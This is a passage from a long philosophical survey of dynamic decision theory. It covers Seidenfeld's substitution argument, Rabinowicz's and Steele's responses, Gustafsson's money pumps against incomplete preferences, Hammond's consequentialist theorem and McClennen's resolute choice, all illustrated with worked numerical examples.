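E-admissibility permits S when X is the only alternative but forbids S when Y is also available, so it does not choose by ranking the options. But each model still satisfies independence, which is why the agent passes Seidenfeld's test.

Suppose she is indifferent between two options because they have the same expected utility on every model. On each model, a plan's expected utility is the probability of reaching the later node multiplied by the expected utility of the option she takes there, plus what the other branches contribute. Replacing one of the two options with the other at that node changes none of these numbers on any model, so the options that were best on some model remain so, both at the later node and at the start.

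The swap used against the maxmin agent is not available here, because no sure payment is exactly as good as X. X is worth anything from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the model, while a sure payment is worth the same on every model. The general proof above also fails for this agent, because its first assumption is that every option has an equivalent sum. She is still indifferent between the ticket for X or Y and a sure 0.50, since the ticket is worth 0.50 on every model, and she can exchange one for the other anywhere without effect.

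So the test may be unfair. The maxmin agent also passes if we only allow swaps between options that have the same expected utility on every model, since the lowest expected utility can't change if none of them does. She fails only on additional swaps, such as the one between X and 0.25, which she has to accept because her ranking is complete and which the incomplete agent never faces.

Someone might object that the incomplete agent also fails if we swap options across a preferential gap. Suppose she can choose between the ticket for X or Y and a sure 0.49. She must take the ticket, which is worth 0.50 on every model. But she has a gap between X and S, and if we replace X with S, the ticket is worth between 0.325 and 0.575. The sure 0.49 then becomes admissible, so she does fail this version of the test.

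However, a gap in the incomplete agent's preferences gives her no reason to treat two options as interchangeable, even in a single choice. She prefers S to a sure 0.39 but does not prefer X to it, so S and X already compare differently with other options. The maxmin agent ranks X and a sure 0.25 equally, and whatever beats one on its own beats the other, so it is more surprising that she cannot exchange them at the end of a tree. Seidenfeld's test therefore examines whether an agent can rely on her judgements that options are equally good, and the incomplete agent does well partly because she makes fewer such judgements. That is a real advantage, but her gaps may cause trouble that this test could not reveal.

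To explain why people choose as they do in Ellsberg's case, Levi also uses security to break ties among the options that E-admissibility permits. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, finds this two-stage rule plausible but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than violating ordering alone would.

### Whether the test presupposes independence

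McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, objected that someone who rejects independence will see little reason to accept Seidenfeld's condition. By independence, an agent may swap equally good prizes in a lottery without changing the lottery's value, and by Seidenfeld's condition, she may swap equally good options at a later choice node without changing the value of the plan that leads there. The maxmin agent already prefers a coin toss for X or Y to a coin toss for 0.25 or Y, although she considers X no better than 0.25. If she may have this preference between lotteries, it is unclear why she should give it up when a choice node comes after the toss.

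Seidenfeld's *Rejoinder* (1988) tries to answer the objection by deriving dynamic substitution from premises that a sophisticated agent already accepts. He uses ordering, stable values, and a premise that he calls dynamic feasibility, which ties the plans available to an agent to what backward induction supports. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take two plans that are the same except that at one later node the first selects o and the second selects o′, and suppose that the agent is indifferent between o and o′. Let her choose at the start between these two plans and a third that is worse than both. Since o and o′ are both admissible at the later node, dynamic feasibility makes both plans admissible at the start, while the third is not. By ordering, she must then be indifferent between the two plans.
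2. Indifference is transitive, so she remains indifferent if we make further swaps of the same kind at other nodes.
3. An agent with an ordering treats equally ranked plans alike whatever else is available. So replacing one of these plans with another never affects what is admissible, which is dynamic substitution.

None of these premises involves lotteries with equally good prizes, so if the proof is valid, McClennen's objection fails. But Rabinowicz argues that the proof's first step is invalid. He had already said so in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), and he returned to the dispute in English in *On Seidenfeld's Criticism of Sophisticated Violations of the Independence Axiom* (1997).

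His counterexample uses the gamble and its equivalent sum of money, but one with the maxmin agent has simpler numbers. Suppose that at the start she can take a sure 0.10 or a coin flip that gives her Y on tails and a choice between X and a sure 0.25 on heads. She is indifferent between X and 0.25, so both are admissible after heads. At the start, the sure 0.10 is worse than either plan for the coin flip, as Seidenfeld requires. But the plan to take X is worth 0.50 and the plan to take 0.25 is worth only 0.25, so only the plan to take X is admissible.

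This reply assumes that the agent will carry out a plan unless she has a positive reason to leave it. When two moves tie, Rabinowicz has her work through the tree once for each, supposing each time that she will make that move. The economist Geir Asheim had recently developed a similar treatment. Rabinowicz suspects that Seidenfeld would reject this approach, so he also considers what follows if an agent can't count on herself to break a tie in favour of her plan.

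She might then think she is equally likely to choose X or 0.25 after heads, so she can't expect to carry out either plan to the end. She can only adopt an incomplete plan to go on and then take one or the other. Neither of Seidenfeld's two plans is available, so neither is admissible, and his first step fails again.

We could defend that step by relaxing the requirement so that a plan is available if she might carry it out. But if she might also depart from the plan, she should value it by what she expects to happen once she starts on it, not by what it prescribes. On either plan, she expects an even chance of X or 0.25 after heads, and Y after tails. The expected utility of this prospect is 0.5625 − 0.25p when R has probability p, so its lowest value is 0.375. Both plans therefore have the same value and are admissible, so the first step holds.

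Ordering then becomes the problem. Suppose her other option at the start is worth 0.30 instead of 0.10. With X and 0.25 both available after heads, she goes on, because going on is worth 0.375. If we remove only X, going on is worth 0.25, so she takes the 0.30. If we remove only the 0.25, going on is worth 0.50, so she goes on. The value of the plan to take 0.25 thus depends on whether X is also available, because that affects what she expects to do. She has no reason to rank plans in a fixed order when their values depend on the alternatives, and without such an order the rest of Seidenfeld's proof does not follow.

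Rabinowicz's criticism succeeds against the proof, because no single treatment of ties makes both the first step valid and the ordering premise plausible. But it doesn't remove the losses described earlier. In those cases the agent strictly prefers to abandon her plan at the later node, so no rule for breaking ties can protect her.

### Ties and stable preferences

In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) objects that the counterexample does not account for his assumption that preferences remain stable throughout the tree. He considers an agent who is indifferent between a and b but prefers an even chance of f or b to an even chance of f or a. He argues that if she reasons by backward induction, she cannot remain indifferent between a and b at certain choice nodes.

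His argument relies on tie-breaking rules, which he thinks we need to recognise indifference even in single choices. An agent who picks b may prefer it or be indifferent. In the maxmin example, a is the sure 0.25, b is X and f is Y. If she always takes X after heads because she planned to, she chooses there as someone who prefers X would. Seidenfeld can then say that her preference between X and 0.25 has changed since she made the plan, and that his proof was never meant to cover such an agent.

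Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, responded by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable. Adding a small bonus to the option the agent passed over can show whether her preference has changed. If her preferences are stable and she is offered a sure 0.26 after heads instead of 0.25, she takes it and gives up X. So she was still indifferent between X and the sure 0.25, and kept to her plan only because she had no reason to abandon it. Keeping to a plan when indifferent is also compatible with separability, since both moves were rational at that node whatever had come before.

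But breaking ties in this way gives her little protection, as the same bonus shows. If she is offered 0.25 after heads, she can count on taking X, and going on is worth 0.50. If she is offered 0.26, she knows that she will take the 0.26, and going on is worth only 0.255. A trader can therefore almost halve the value she places on the whole prospect by making one of her later options slightly better. Rabinowicz can consistently accept this result, because his agent violates independence and reasons by backward induction. Still, a reply that depends on an exact tie is of limited use to an agent who wants to carry out her plans.

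Seidenfeld restated the argument in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* (2000) by connecting an agent's preferences at the start with her preferences later. A called-off act is one that takes effect only if some chance event occurs. A hypothetical act is one that she evaluates on the supposition that the event has occurred, and a constant act doesn't depend on the event at all. The argument has three links:

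- Independence connects her present preferences between called-off acts with her present preferences between constant acts.
- If she doesn't care about the chance event for its own sake, her present preferences between constant acts match her present preferences between hypothetical acts.
- If her preferences are stable, those hypothetical preferences match what she will prefer once the event has occurred.

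At the start, the maxmin agent is indifferent between X and 0.25. She does not care about the coin itself, so she is also indifferent between them on the supposition that it lands heads. Her preferences are stable, so she will still be indifferent if it does land heads, and both options will be admissible. Yet at the start she strictly prefers receiving X on heads and Y on tails to receiving 0.25 on heads and Y on tails. Seidenfeld concludes that an agent who violates independence is inconsistent, because two acts are both admissible in the same sequential decision even though she strictly prefers one of them.

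An agent who violates independence can accept everything up to that conclusion. Whether it describes an inconsistency depends on when we judge which acts are admissible. After heads, she may take either X or 0.25, but before the toss she may adopt only the plan to take X, if she can rely on herself to carry it out. To call this inconsistent, Seidenfeld has to assume that if a move is admissible at the later node, a plan containing it is admissible from the start. Rabinowicz's original criticism targeted that assumption.

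### How to predict a choice between equals

The philosopher Katie Steele thinks that critics have misidentified the central issue. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), she compares two generalisations of expected utility theory that she finds plausible. Cumulative prospect theory, a later form of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, relaxes independence, while Levi's theory relaxes at least ordering.

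Steele starts with arguments for keeping both ordering and independence. Hammond, who made his case against Seidenfeld in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), derives the axioms from the idea that only consequences should matter in a decision tree. Steele criticises that derivation and offers a replacement modelled on a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had also argued, in *Decisions Without Ordering*, that agents need independence to avoid a form of Dutch book when they choose in sequence. But some philosophers deny that such a sure loss shows any irrationality. Steele thinks Seidenfeld's argument matters for them because it uses other grounds to distinguish theories without independence from theories without ordering.

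On her reconstruction, the critical issue is how an agent should model her own future choices between branches to which she is indifferent. She thinks this makes the argument much more persuasive than other commentators had taken it to be. Suppose again that the maxmin agent will choose between X and 0.25 on heads and receive Y on tails. Going on is worth 0.50 if she expects to take X, 0.25 if she expects to take the sure payment, and 0.375 if she considers the two equally likely. If she can take S at the start, she should go on in the first case and take S in the others. So she can't decide what to do now without predicting how she will break the tie, and her preferences at the later node give her no basis for that prediction.

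An expected utility maximiser avoids this difficulty. If she thinks R has a probability of 0.25, then X is worth 0.25 to her and Y is worth 0.75. She too is indifferent between X and the sure payment after heads, but continuing is worth 0.50 whichever she takes, so she can plan without knowing how she will break the tie.

Steele also considers how someone might resist Seidenfeld's conclusions. The maxmin agent could adopt a policy of breaking ties in favour of the plan she has already chosen, as Rabinowicz's counterexample requires. This gives her the prediction she needs, at least when the tie is exact. She could also become resolute, which would protect her plan even without a tie. Steele's version of the argument challenges a sophisticated agent who has neither policy, but it doesn't show that every agent's preferences must satisfy independence.

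It also raises the question of fairness again, more seriously, because an agent with preferential gaps has to predict her own choices as well. Suppose she can choose between X and S on heads and receives Y on tails. If she expects to keep X, going on is worth 0.50 on every model. If she expects to take S, it is worth between 0.325 and 0.575. Her preferences don't determine which she will choose, and she will be in this position more often than the maxmin agent, because gaps don't require two options to have exactly the same value.

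But she has more freedom than the maxmin agent to decide in advance. If the sure payment rises from 0.40 to 0.41, there is still a gap in her preferences between it and X, so she can plan to keep X and carry out that plan without acting against any preference. The maxmin agent could do so only if the payment stayed at exactly 0.25.

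## Whether incomplete preferences only permit a loss or can force one

An agent with a preferential gap can lose by choosing one way now and the other way later, even though neither choice goes against her preferences. Suppose she holds a sure 0.50. A trader offers to exchange it for a later choice between a sure 0.45 and X, the bet on R, which is worth between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the probability model. She has a gap between 0.50 and X, so she may accept the exchange in order to get X. She also has a gap between X and 0.45, so she may then take the 0.45. If she does both, she ends up with 0.45 when she could have kept 0.50 by refusing the exchange.

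*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this tree the Single-Souring Money Pump, because 0.45 is a souring of 0.50. The pump is non-forcing, since her preferences neither prohibit nor require either step. Gustafsson admits that it would be a poor way to make money from her, because she might well take X, and then the trader would only have sold her a bet for 0.50.

Complete preferences rule out this loss. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between X and 0.50 prefers X to 0.45, so she takes X if she makes the exchange. The maxmin agent values X at 0.25, so she would take the 0.45 after the exchange. She foresees this and keeps her 0.50.

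The unanimity agent can protect herself too. She can pick one model from her set and, at every node, do whatever has the highest expected utility on it. Her preferences never forbid this, because no alternative is better on every model. If she picks a model on which R has probability 0.60, she makes the exchange and takes X, and if she picks one on which it has probability 0.40, she keeps the 0.50. An expected utility maximiser with foresight never suffers a sure loss in a finite tree, so neither does she. She suffers one only if she follows one model at the first node and a different one at the second, which her preferences allow but don't require.

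### Two bets on a tennis match

In *Lecture 4*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2025) compares many decision theories using a pair of bets on a tennis match that Paolini is about to play. Two bookmakers each offer a bet that costs £1 and can pay £3. One pays if she wins, and the other pays if she loses.

| Choice | Paolini wins | Paolini loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first bet only | +£2 | −£1 |
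| Accept the second bet only | −£1 | +£2 |
| Accept both | +£1 | +£1 |
| Decline both | £0 | £0 |

Declining both bets is worse than accepting both, whether or not Paolini wins. If we treat pounds as units of utility, an expected utility maximiser never declines both. She accepts the first bet if she thinks Paolini's chance of winning is above 1/3 and the second if she thinks it is below 2/3, and every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions.

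The cautious risk-weighted agent, with r(p) = p², declines both bets if she thinks the match is even. Each bet is worth −1 + r(0.5) × 3 = −0.25 to her, so she has to refuse it. If the maxmin agent knows only that Paolini's chance lies between 0.25 and 0.75, each bet has a lowest expected utility of −0.25, so she has to refuse both as well. The unanimity agent with the same range finds each bet worth between −0.25 and 1.25, so she can't rank betting against not betting. She may decline both bets, but she may also accept both.

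Pettigrew adds that every theory that departs from expected utility faces some sequence of this kind, and he lists several possible defences. Two are open to any agent. The first is that there may be no commodity in which utility is linear, so nobody could set up the bets. The second is that a loss may not be irrational if an agent's successive selves bring it about together. Another defence, which Pettigrew credits to Seidenfeld, is open only to an agent with incomplete preferences. It holds that a sure loss shows irrationality only if the agent's theory made the loss mandatory.

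The example is weaker evidence for this contrast than it looks, because it assumes that the agent judges each bet on its own. Suppose the risk-weighted agent knows that both bets are coming and counts the first when she decides about the second. Once she has accepted the first, adding the second turns a gamble worth −0.25 into a sure £1, so she would accept it. Foreseeing this, she accepts both and collects £1. The maxmin agent reasons the same way. The fee-paying tree is better evidence against these two agents, because they pay the fee even if they look ahead. Looking ahead does not guarantee the unanimity agent the £1 either, since she may decline the first bet planning to take the second, and then decline that one too.

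### How caution can force a payment

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the exchange in the first tree, because she should be cautious about her own unpredictable choices. His case doesn't rest on losses that are merely permitted. He calls the rule she should follow precautionary backward induction. For each option, she considers every result she could reach through rationally permitted later choices. An option is irrational if at least one of its possible results is worse than some possible result of the alternative, and no possible result of the alternative is worse than any of its own.

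Under this rule, she should keep the 0.50 in the first tree, because the exchange might leave her with 0.45, which is worse, or with X, which is not better. She should also accept the first of Pettigrew's bets, because declining might leave her with nothing and accepting carries no comparable risk.

So caution protects her in both cases. But Gustafsson constructs a tree, the Precaution Money Pump, in which caution makes her pay. She starts with 0.50 again. The trader makes up to four offers, and the trading stops as soon as she accepts one.

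| Node | Offer in exchange for her 0.50 | If she refuses | What precaution tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | She goes on to node 2 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.40 | She goes on to node 3 | She may do either |
| 3 | X | She goes on to node 4 | Accept |
| 4 | X minus 0.05 | She keeps 0.50 | She may do either |

We can work backwards from the last offer:

- At node 4, X minus 0.05 is worth between 0.20 and 0.70, so she has a gap between it and 0.50 and might choose either.
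- At node 3, refusing X might therefore leave her with X minus 0.05, which is worse than X on every model, or with 0.50, which is not better than X. She accepts X.
- At node 2, refusing 0.40 leads to X. She has a gap between the two and might choose either.
- At node 1, refusing 0.45 might leave her with 0.40, which is worse, or with X, which is not better. She accepts 0.45.

She has paid 0.05, although she could have kept her 0.50 by refusing all four offers. If the reasoning is right, this pump forces her to pay, so we can't defend her preferences by saying that they only ever permit losses.

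An expected utility maximiser would not pay, whatever probability she gave to R. Refusing the first two offers lets her choose between X and 0.50, and the better of these is worth at least 0.50 to her. The maxmin agent refuses every offer, because X is worth only 0.25 to her. So the unanimity agent loses money in this tree and the maxmin agent does not, the opposite of what happened with the ticket for X or Y.

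As in his pump against violations of independence, Gustafsson doesn't need to assume that the agent would trust her own rationality after a mistake. This time he shows it by contradiction. Suppose first that she could rationally reach every later node. She might then make either choice at node 4, so refusing X at node 3 would be irrational, and she could not have reached node 4 rationally. Now suppose that she could rationally reach node 3 but not node 4. She would accept X at node 3, so at node 2 she might choose either 0.40 or X. Refusing 0.45 at node 1 would then be irrational, so she could not have reached node 3 rationally either. Finally, suppose that she could rationally reach node 2 but not node 3. She would then take 0.40 at node 2, which is worse than the 0.45 she refused. So she can't rationally refuse the first offer.

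The loss can also be much larger than 0.05. A gap between X and a sure sum persists if we reduce both by the same amount. So Gustafsson can add earlier rounds to the tree, with larger payments, until the agent pays a large sum at the start to get rid of the trader.

### Why she should be cautious

Precaution is what turns a permitted loss into a forced one. Without it, she could refuse every offer by following a single model on which R has a probability of, say, 0.40. Gustafsson gives an informal reason for it, which is that going on has a possible downside and no possible upside. He also derives the part of the rule that he needs from four premises. Applied to the first tree, the derivation runs as follows:

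1. Making the exchange and then taking 0.45 is an irrational sequence of choices, because she knew the whole tree and could have kept 0.50.
2. If a sequence is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. This is the principle of rational decomposition.
3. By separability, the second choice is not irrational. When she makes it, the 0.50 is gone, and she does not prefer X to 0.45. So the first choice is irrational if she goes on to take 0.45.
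4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later. This is future-choice independence. So the first choice is irrational even if she would go on to take X.

Someone might deny the third step and blame the second choice, for example by appealing to forward induction, where the agent assumes that her past choices were rational and works out what she must do to keep them so. If making the exchange was rational, she must have been after X, so she has to take X now. Gustafsson replies that it is hard to see why she should care, at the second node, whether her first choice was rational, since the 0.50 is by then a sunk cost. He also suggests that if she ended up with 0.45, she would regret the first choice, because there she turned down 0.50, which she prefers to 0.45. At the second node she turned down only X, which she doesn't prefer to 0.45.

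One could also deny the second step and say that the sequence is irrational although neither choice is. Gustafsson answers that people could never follow this verdict, because they act at particular times and never choose a whole sequence at once. We could make the verdict useful by saying that the agent must not complete the sequence, but then we are calling her last choice irrational, so the principle of decomposition still holds.

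Future-choice independence is harder to deny. It would be odd if an exchange made today became irrational because of what the agent happened to do tomorrow. But the principle concerns only what she will in fact do. As Gustafsson says, what she now believes about her later choices may still matter, and precaution is most open to doubt on this point.

### An agent who knows how she will choose

Suppose she is certain that she will take X after the exchange, perhaps because she always chooses the riskier option when she has a preferential gap. The exchange then seems to swap 0.50 for X, which her preferences allow her to do directly. So it is unclear why she should be cautious.

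Gustafsson points out that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so it should apply even if she is certain. He suspects the objection seems strong because we slip into thinking she would be irrational to depart from her usual way of settling gaps in her preferences. Such a requirement would block the derivation, but it would also violate separability, because the choice between X and 0.45 would then depend on something other than those two options. In the longer tree, he considers an agent who reaches node 4 having planned to keep her 0.50. She rejected the plan that ends with X minus 0.05 only because she could have had X instead. At node 4 she can no longer have X, so he sees nothing irrational in her taking X minus 0.05.

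This answer shows that she may depart from her usual way of choosing, but the objection needs only the claim that she won't. Suppose she has good evidence that she will take X, makes the exchange for that reason, and then unexpectedly takes 0.45. The second choice is rational by separability. The first also seems rational, because people may rely on well-founded predictions about themselves, as sophisticated choice requires them to. If so, two rational choices have led her to a dominated result, and the first two steps of the derivation can't both be right. The maxmin agent can't give that answer when she holds her ticket for X or Y. She strictly prefers to swap at the later node, so her preferences force the prediction that costs her money.

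Certainty also matters in the longer tree. If she knows she would refuse the last two offers, then refusing the second is worth 0.50 to her. That is more than 0.40 and more than the 0.45 offered at node 1, so she is required to refuse both.

Most people are less sure of themselves than this. Precaution still looks too strict if she is uncertain, because it doesn't take into account how likely each choice is. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse at every node where her preferences leave both open. Refusing X at node 3 is then worth between 0.35 and 0.60, depending on the model. Refusing is better than X on models where R is improbable and worse where R is probable, so she has a gap and may refuse. Refusing 0.45 at node 1 is worth between 0.35 and about 0.54, so she may refuse that too. She would have to accept the 0.45 only if she thought the probability of her taking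 the 0.40 at node 2 was above about 0.82.

An agent who treats her own later choices like other uncertain events, evaluating them separately under each model, is not normally forced to pay. She is forced to pay only if she guards against the worst choice she might permissibly make, however unlikely she is to make it. A maxmin agent takes a similar attitude towards events in the world, and someone who rejected maxmin in favour of unanimity has little reason to take that attitude towards her own choices.

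The pump also relies on Gustafsson's assumption that a gap responds in the same way whichever option is soured. He reasons that a gap involves some perplexity about how two options compare, and that this should work in both directions. Unanimity preferences can violate the assumption at the edge of a gap. X is worth at least 0.25 on every model and exactly 0.25 on one, so on that model it is no better than a sure 0.25, which leaves a gap between them. Any reduction in the sure sum makes X better on every model and closes the gap, while a small reduction in X leaves it open. But the pump still works against her, because all the gaps in it are well away from the edges.

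### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond's case against incomplete preferences doesn't mention exploitation or precaution. As Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, explains, his two papers of 1988 started from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. He assumes that some rule marks the acceptable moves at each choice node, and he places three conditions on the rule:

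- It covers every finite decision tree with consequences of the relevant kind, as long as each branch at a chance node has a positive probability.
- It treats a choice node in the same way whether the node is part of a larger tree or the start of a separate one. This is dynamic consistency.
- What the agent may end up with depends only on which results the tree makes possible, and not on its shape. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

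From these he derives that the agent's behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If small changes in probabilities never abruptly change which moves are acceptable, the ranking also maximises expected utility. Completeness and independence, both disputed axioms, therefore follow from conditions that may seem easier to accept.

The first tree shows why gaps fail these conditions. Its possible results are 0.50, 0.45 and X. In a single choice among all three, the agent could take 0.50 or X but not 0.45, because 0.50 is better than 0.45 on every model. Consequentialism therefore requires that she may reach both 0.50 and X in the tree, and only those. If the later choice between 0.45 and X stood alone, she could take either, so by consistency she may take either after the exchange. Consequentialism then fails whether or not she may make the exchange. If she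 may, she may end up with 0.45, and if she may not, she cannot reach X.

The maxmin agent fails in a similar way with her ticket for X or Y. If she were choosing among complete plans, she would plan to keep X on heads. But consistency requires her to choose as she would if she faced that choice alone, so she swaps X for S. If Hammond's conditions are right, then, both agents are irrational, and Seidenfeld is wrong to treat them differently.

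There are several ways to resist Hammond's argument. An agent might care only about consequences and still reject the condition he calls consequentialism. If she reasons by backward induction, she considers only the results she can reach, given what she will do later. Her later choices may rule out a result in one decision tree but not in another, even though both trees contain it. She then ends up with different results in the two trees, although she cares only about results. A resolute agent rejects consistency instead.

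The first condition is also more demanding than its wording suggests. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted the AI model Claude Opus 5's plain-language summary of the 1988 theorem and reported that Hammond thought it very good. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect a decision has to count as part of the consequences, even regret or sunk costs. An agent might then say that 0.45 after turning down 0.50 is a different consequence from 0.45 on its own. But the theorem needs trees in which any consequence can appear alongside any other, and no tree can offer "0.45 after turning down 0.50" to someone who never had the 0.50. Gustafsson faces the same difficulty with his pumps. He responds by restricting what a rational agent may care about, arguing that she may not care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. Hammond's theorem seems to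 need a similar restriction.

Another criticism is that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour with complete preferences. This is because Hammond's rule always marks at least one move as acceptable, and if it marks two, the theorem counts them as equally good. Anthony DiGiovanni, who raised this objection in reply to Grilo, was asking instead whether an agent should have complete preferences when she compares her options before acting.

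DiGiovanni is right that someone could satisfy Hammond's conditions without ever comparing two options precisely. Whenever she was stuck, she could pick arbitrarily and let that pick settle how the two options compare in every later choice. But Hammond's conditions do exclude an agent whose choices reveal gaps in her preferences, as the first tree showed. If she may choose either 0.50 or X, and either 0.45 or X, but never 0.45 over 0.50, she cannot be indifferent in both cases without violating transitivity.

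According to Gustafsson, completeness requires only that a person be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. She need not have ranked every pair in advance, which would be impossible. An option she has not yet considered therefore creates no gap in her preferences. She has a gap only if she would still rank neither option at least as high as the other after comparing them.

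Hammond has since revised the argument. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he replaces consequentialism with a related condition on preferences, which he calls prerationality. He told Grilo that he regards this as an advance on the 1988 paper.

### Whether a dominated sequence is irrational

Gustafsson's derivation starts from the claim that it is irrational to make the exchange and then take 0.45. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* rejects a closely related claim but accepts principles similar to decomposition and separability. It uses Ruth Chang's example of someone who has, in effect, a preferential gap between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She picks one and can then swap it for a slightly worse version of the other. If she swaps, she ends up with a worse version of the drink she first turned down. The question is whether this makes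 her less rational than someone who keeps the first drink.

The paper argues that it can't, because of what would follow in a pair of cases. The agent's bets illustrate the structure:

- In one case, she turns down a sure 0.55 for X, and can then keep X or take a sure 0.50. Taking the 0.50 leaves her with less than the 0.55 she turned down.
- In the other, she turns down X plus 0.05 for a sure 0.50, and can then keep the 0.50 or take X. Taking X leaves her with less than the X plus 0.05 she turned down.

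If a dominated sequence is always less rational, she should favour X at the second node in the first case and 0.50 at the second node in the other. In each case, her first choice is the same whether she then keeps or swaps, so the difference in rationality must lie in the second choice. But her options at the second node are X and 0.50 in both cases. If only the available options matter, it can't be true that she should favour X in one case and 0.50 in the other.

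One response is that a sequence can be irrational whatever we say about the individual choices in it. The paper asks what the agent should do, all things considered, when she reaches the second node. If there is no answer, she faces conflicting verdicts about what is rational and has no way to resolve the conflict. If the verdict on the single choice always prevails, the verdict on the sequence makes no difference. If the verdict on the sequence sometimes prevails, what she should do then depends partly on options she no longer has.

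The paper treats this last position as a version of the sunk cost fallacy. It borrows an example in which Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she would not have thought the canal worth finishing had nature built the first half, her past spending gives her no reason to finish it. When neither of two options is better, she may use her past spending to decide between them, as she might toss a coin, but she is not required to. Likewise, an agent with incomplete preferences may stick with her first drink because she chose it first, but we could condemn her for swapping only if she were required to stick with it.

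The positive argument compares her with two parents who have exactly the same preferences for their child. One makes the choice corresponding to coffee or tea, and the other decides whether to keep or swap it. Neither parent can improve the result by changing only their own decision, whatever the other does. On the usual view, neither is irrational if they end up with a dominated result, just as neither player is irrational when both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper concludes that a single person who makes both decisions at different times is no less rational than the parents.

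Buchak used the same comparison to defend sophisticated Rhoda, but it fits the agent with incomplete preferences better, because the parents agree completely and have no conflict to explain.

But the comparison has a weakness. The paper concedes that most of us would advise the agent to choose a drink and stick with it. We would say the same to the second parent, who knows what the first one chose and could avoid the bad result without giving anything up. This advice doesn't show that swapping is irrational, since people may lack a good policy without being irrational. Still, an agent who repeatedly ignored the advice would do worse by her own standards than one who followed it, which someone designing a reliable agent would have reason to care about.

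A further difficulty for the defence that Pettigrew credits to Seidenfeld is that it protects incomplete preferences better than it protects everyone who has them. When preferences force a loss, it is natural to blame the preferences. When they only permit it, they look better, but the person who suffers the loss may look worse, because she could have avoided it without giving up anything she preferred. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* mentions in passing the temptation to judge her more harshly.

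### Which premises condemn which agent

Gustafsson's money pumps against incomplete preferences and against violations of independence share most of their premises. Both assume separability and backward induction, and also that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. The pump against incomplete preferences further assumes that preferential gaps are symmetric, and it needs either precaution or the premises from which he derives it.

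| Assumption | Agent who violates independence | Agent with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are irrational if they force a sure loss, given separability and ordinary backward induction | Condemned | Not condemned |
| The same, but the agent must also be cautious about her own later choices | Condemned | Condemned |
| Preferences are irrational if they so much as permit a sure loss | Condemned | Condemned |
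| Hammond's three conditions hold | Condemned | Condemned |
| Successive selves may each choose rationally and still bring about a loss together | Excused | Excused |

Only the first row supports Seidenfeld's asymmetry. To reach it, we have to accept that a forced loss counts against a set of preferences, deny that a permitted loss does, and reject precaution. The case against precaution is fairly strong, since an agent who assigns reasonable probabilities to her own choices can refuse all four of the trader's offers. It is harder to show that a permitted loss doesn't count against her preferences, because that depends on what we want from a theory of rational preference. Incomplete preferences are acceptable if the theory only has to leave the agent a way to avoid every sure loss. If it has to ensure that she avoids them, she also needs something beyond her preferences, such as a rule for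 choosing between options she can't rank or a habit of keeping to her plans.

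## Resolute choice as a defence of giving up independence

Gustafsson's money pumps, Hammond's theorem and Seidenfeld's argument all assume separability in some form, so an agent who rejects it may escape all three. If McClennen or Machina was right to defend such an agent, someone can have the Allais preferences and never pay for what she could have kept for free.

### McClennen's theory

McClennen published his full theory in 1990. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains it through two ways an agent might compare her options partway through a decision tree. She can compare them as if the tree began at that point, or as the remaining parts of plans she assessed at the start. At node 2 of the fee-paying tree, the risk-weighted agent would gamble if she used the first method and take the $1 million if she used the second.

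Separability requires her choice to agree with the first method, but McClennen's resolute agent follows the second. At node 1 she plans to go on and take the $1 million, and she carries out that plan if she reaches node 2, so she pays no fee.

McClennen showed that ordering and independence follow from four conditions on how an agent chooses in a tree:

- When she chooses once and for all among lotteries, only the probabilities of the final outcomes matter to her.
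- She ranks plans in the same way whether she carries them out step by step or sets a device at the start to make every choice for her.
- She carries out the plan she adopts.
- She satisfies separability.

An agent who violates independence must therefore break at least one of these. Which one depends on how she chooses, and the fee-paying tree shows what it costs her.

| Style | Condition she breaks | What she does | Value of the result at node 1 |
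|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Carrying out her plan | Goes on, then gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Ranking plans as if a device would carry them out | Pays the fee | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Separability | Goes on, then takes $1 million | 1 |

The sophisticated agent would set a device to take the $1 million at node 2, but she rejects the same plan when she has to carry it out herself, because she expects to abandon it.

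This comparison is the core of McClennen's pragmatic argument. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen counted a principle as a requirement of rational choice only if people who break it pursue their aims less effectively than they could have. The resolute agent breaks separability and does better than the other two, so he concluded that separability is not such a requirement. In any tree, she chooses from all the plans it contains, so as long as she ranks everything above its own sourings, she never picks a plan that brings her a sure loss.

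But the table scores all three agents from node 1. At node 2 the resolute agent turns down something that would be worth 1.65 to her in a fresh choice and takes something worth 1, so we need a reason to expect her to go through with it. McClennen pictured the agent as a series of selves who strike a bargain, and he held that resolve is feasible when the earlier and later selves both end up better off than they would without it. The fee-paying tree meets this condition, because without resolve she pays at node 1 and leaves her later self with $1 million minus the fee instead of the full $1 million. The same is true of any tree in which a sophisticated agent suffers a sure loss, because some plan would always have left every later self better off.

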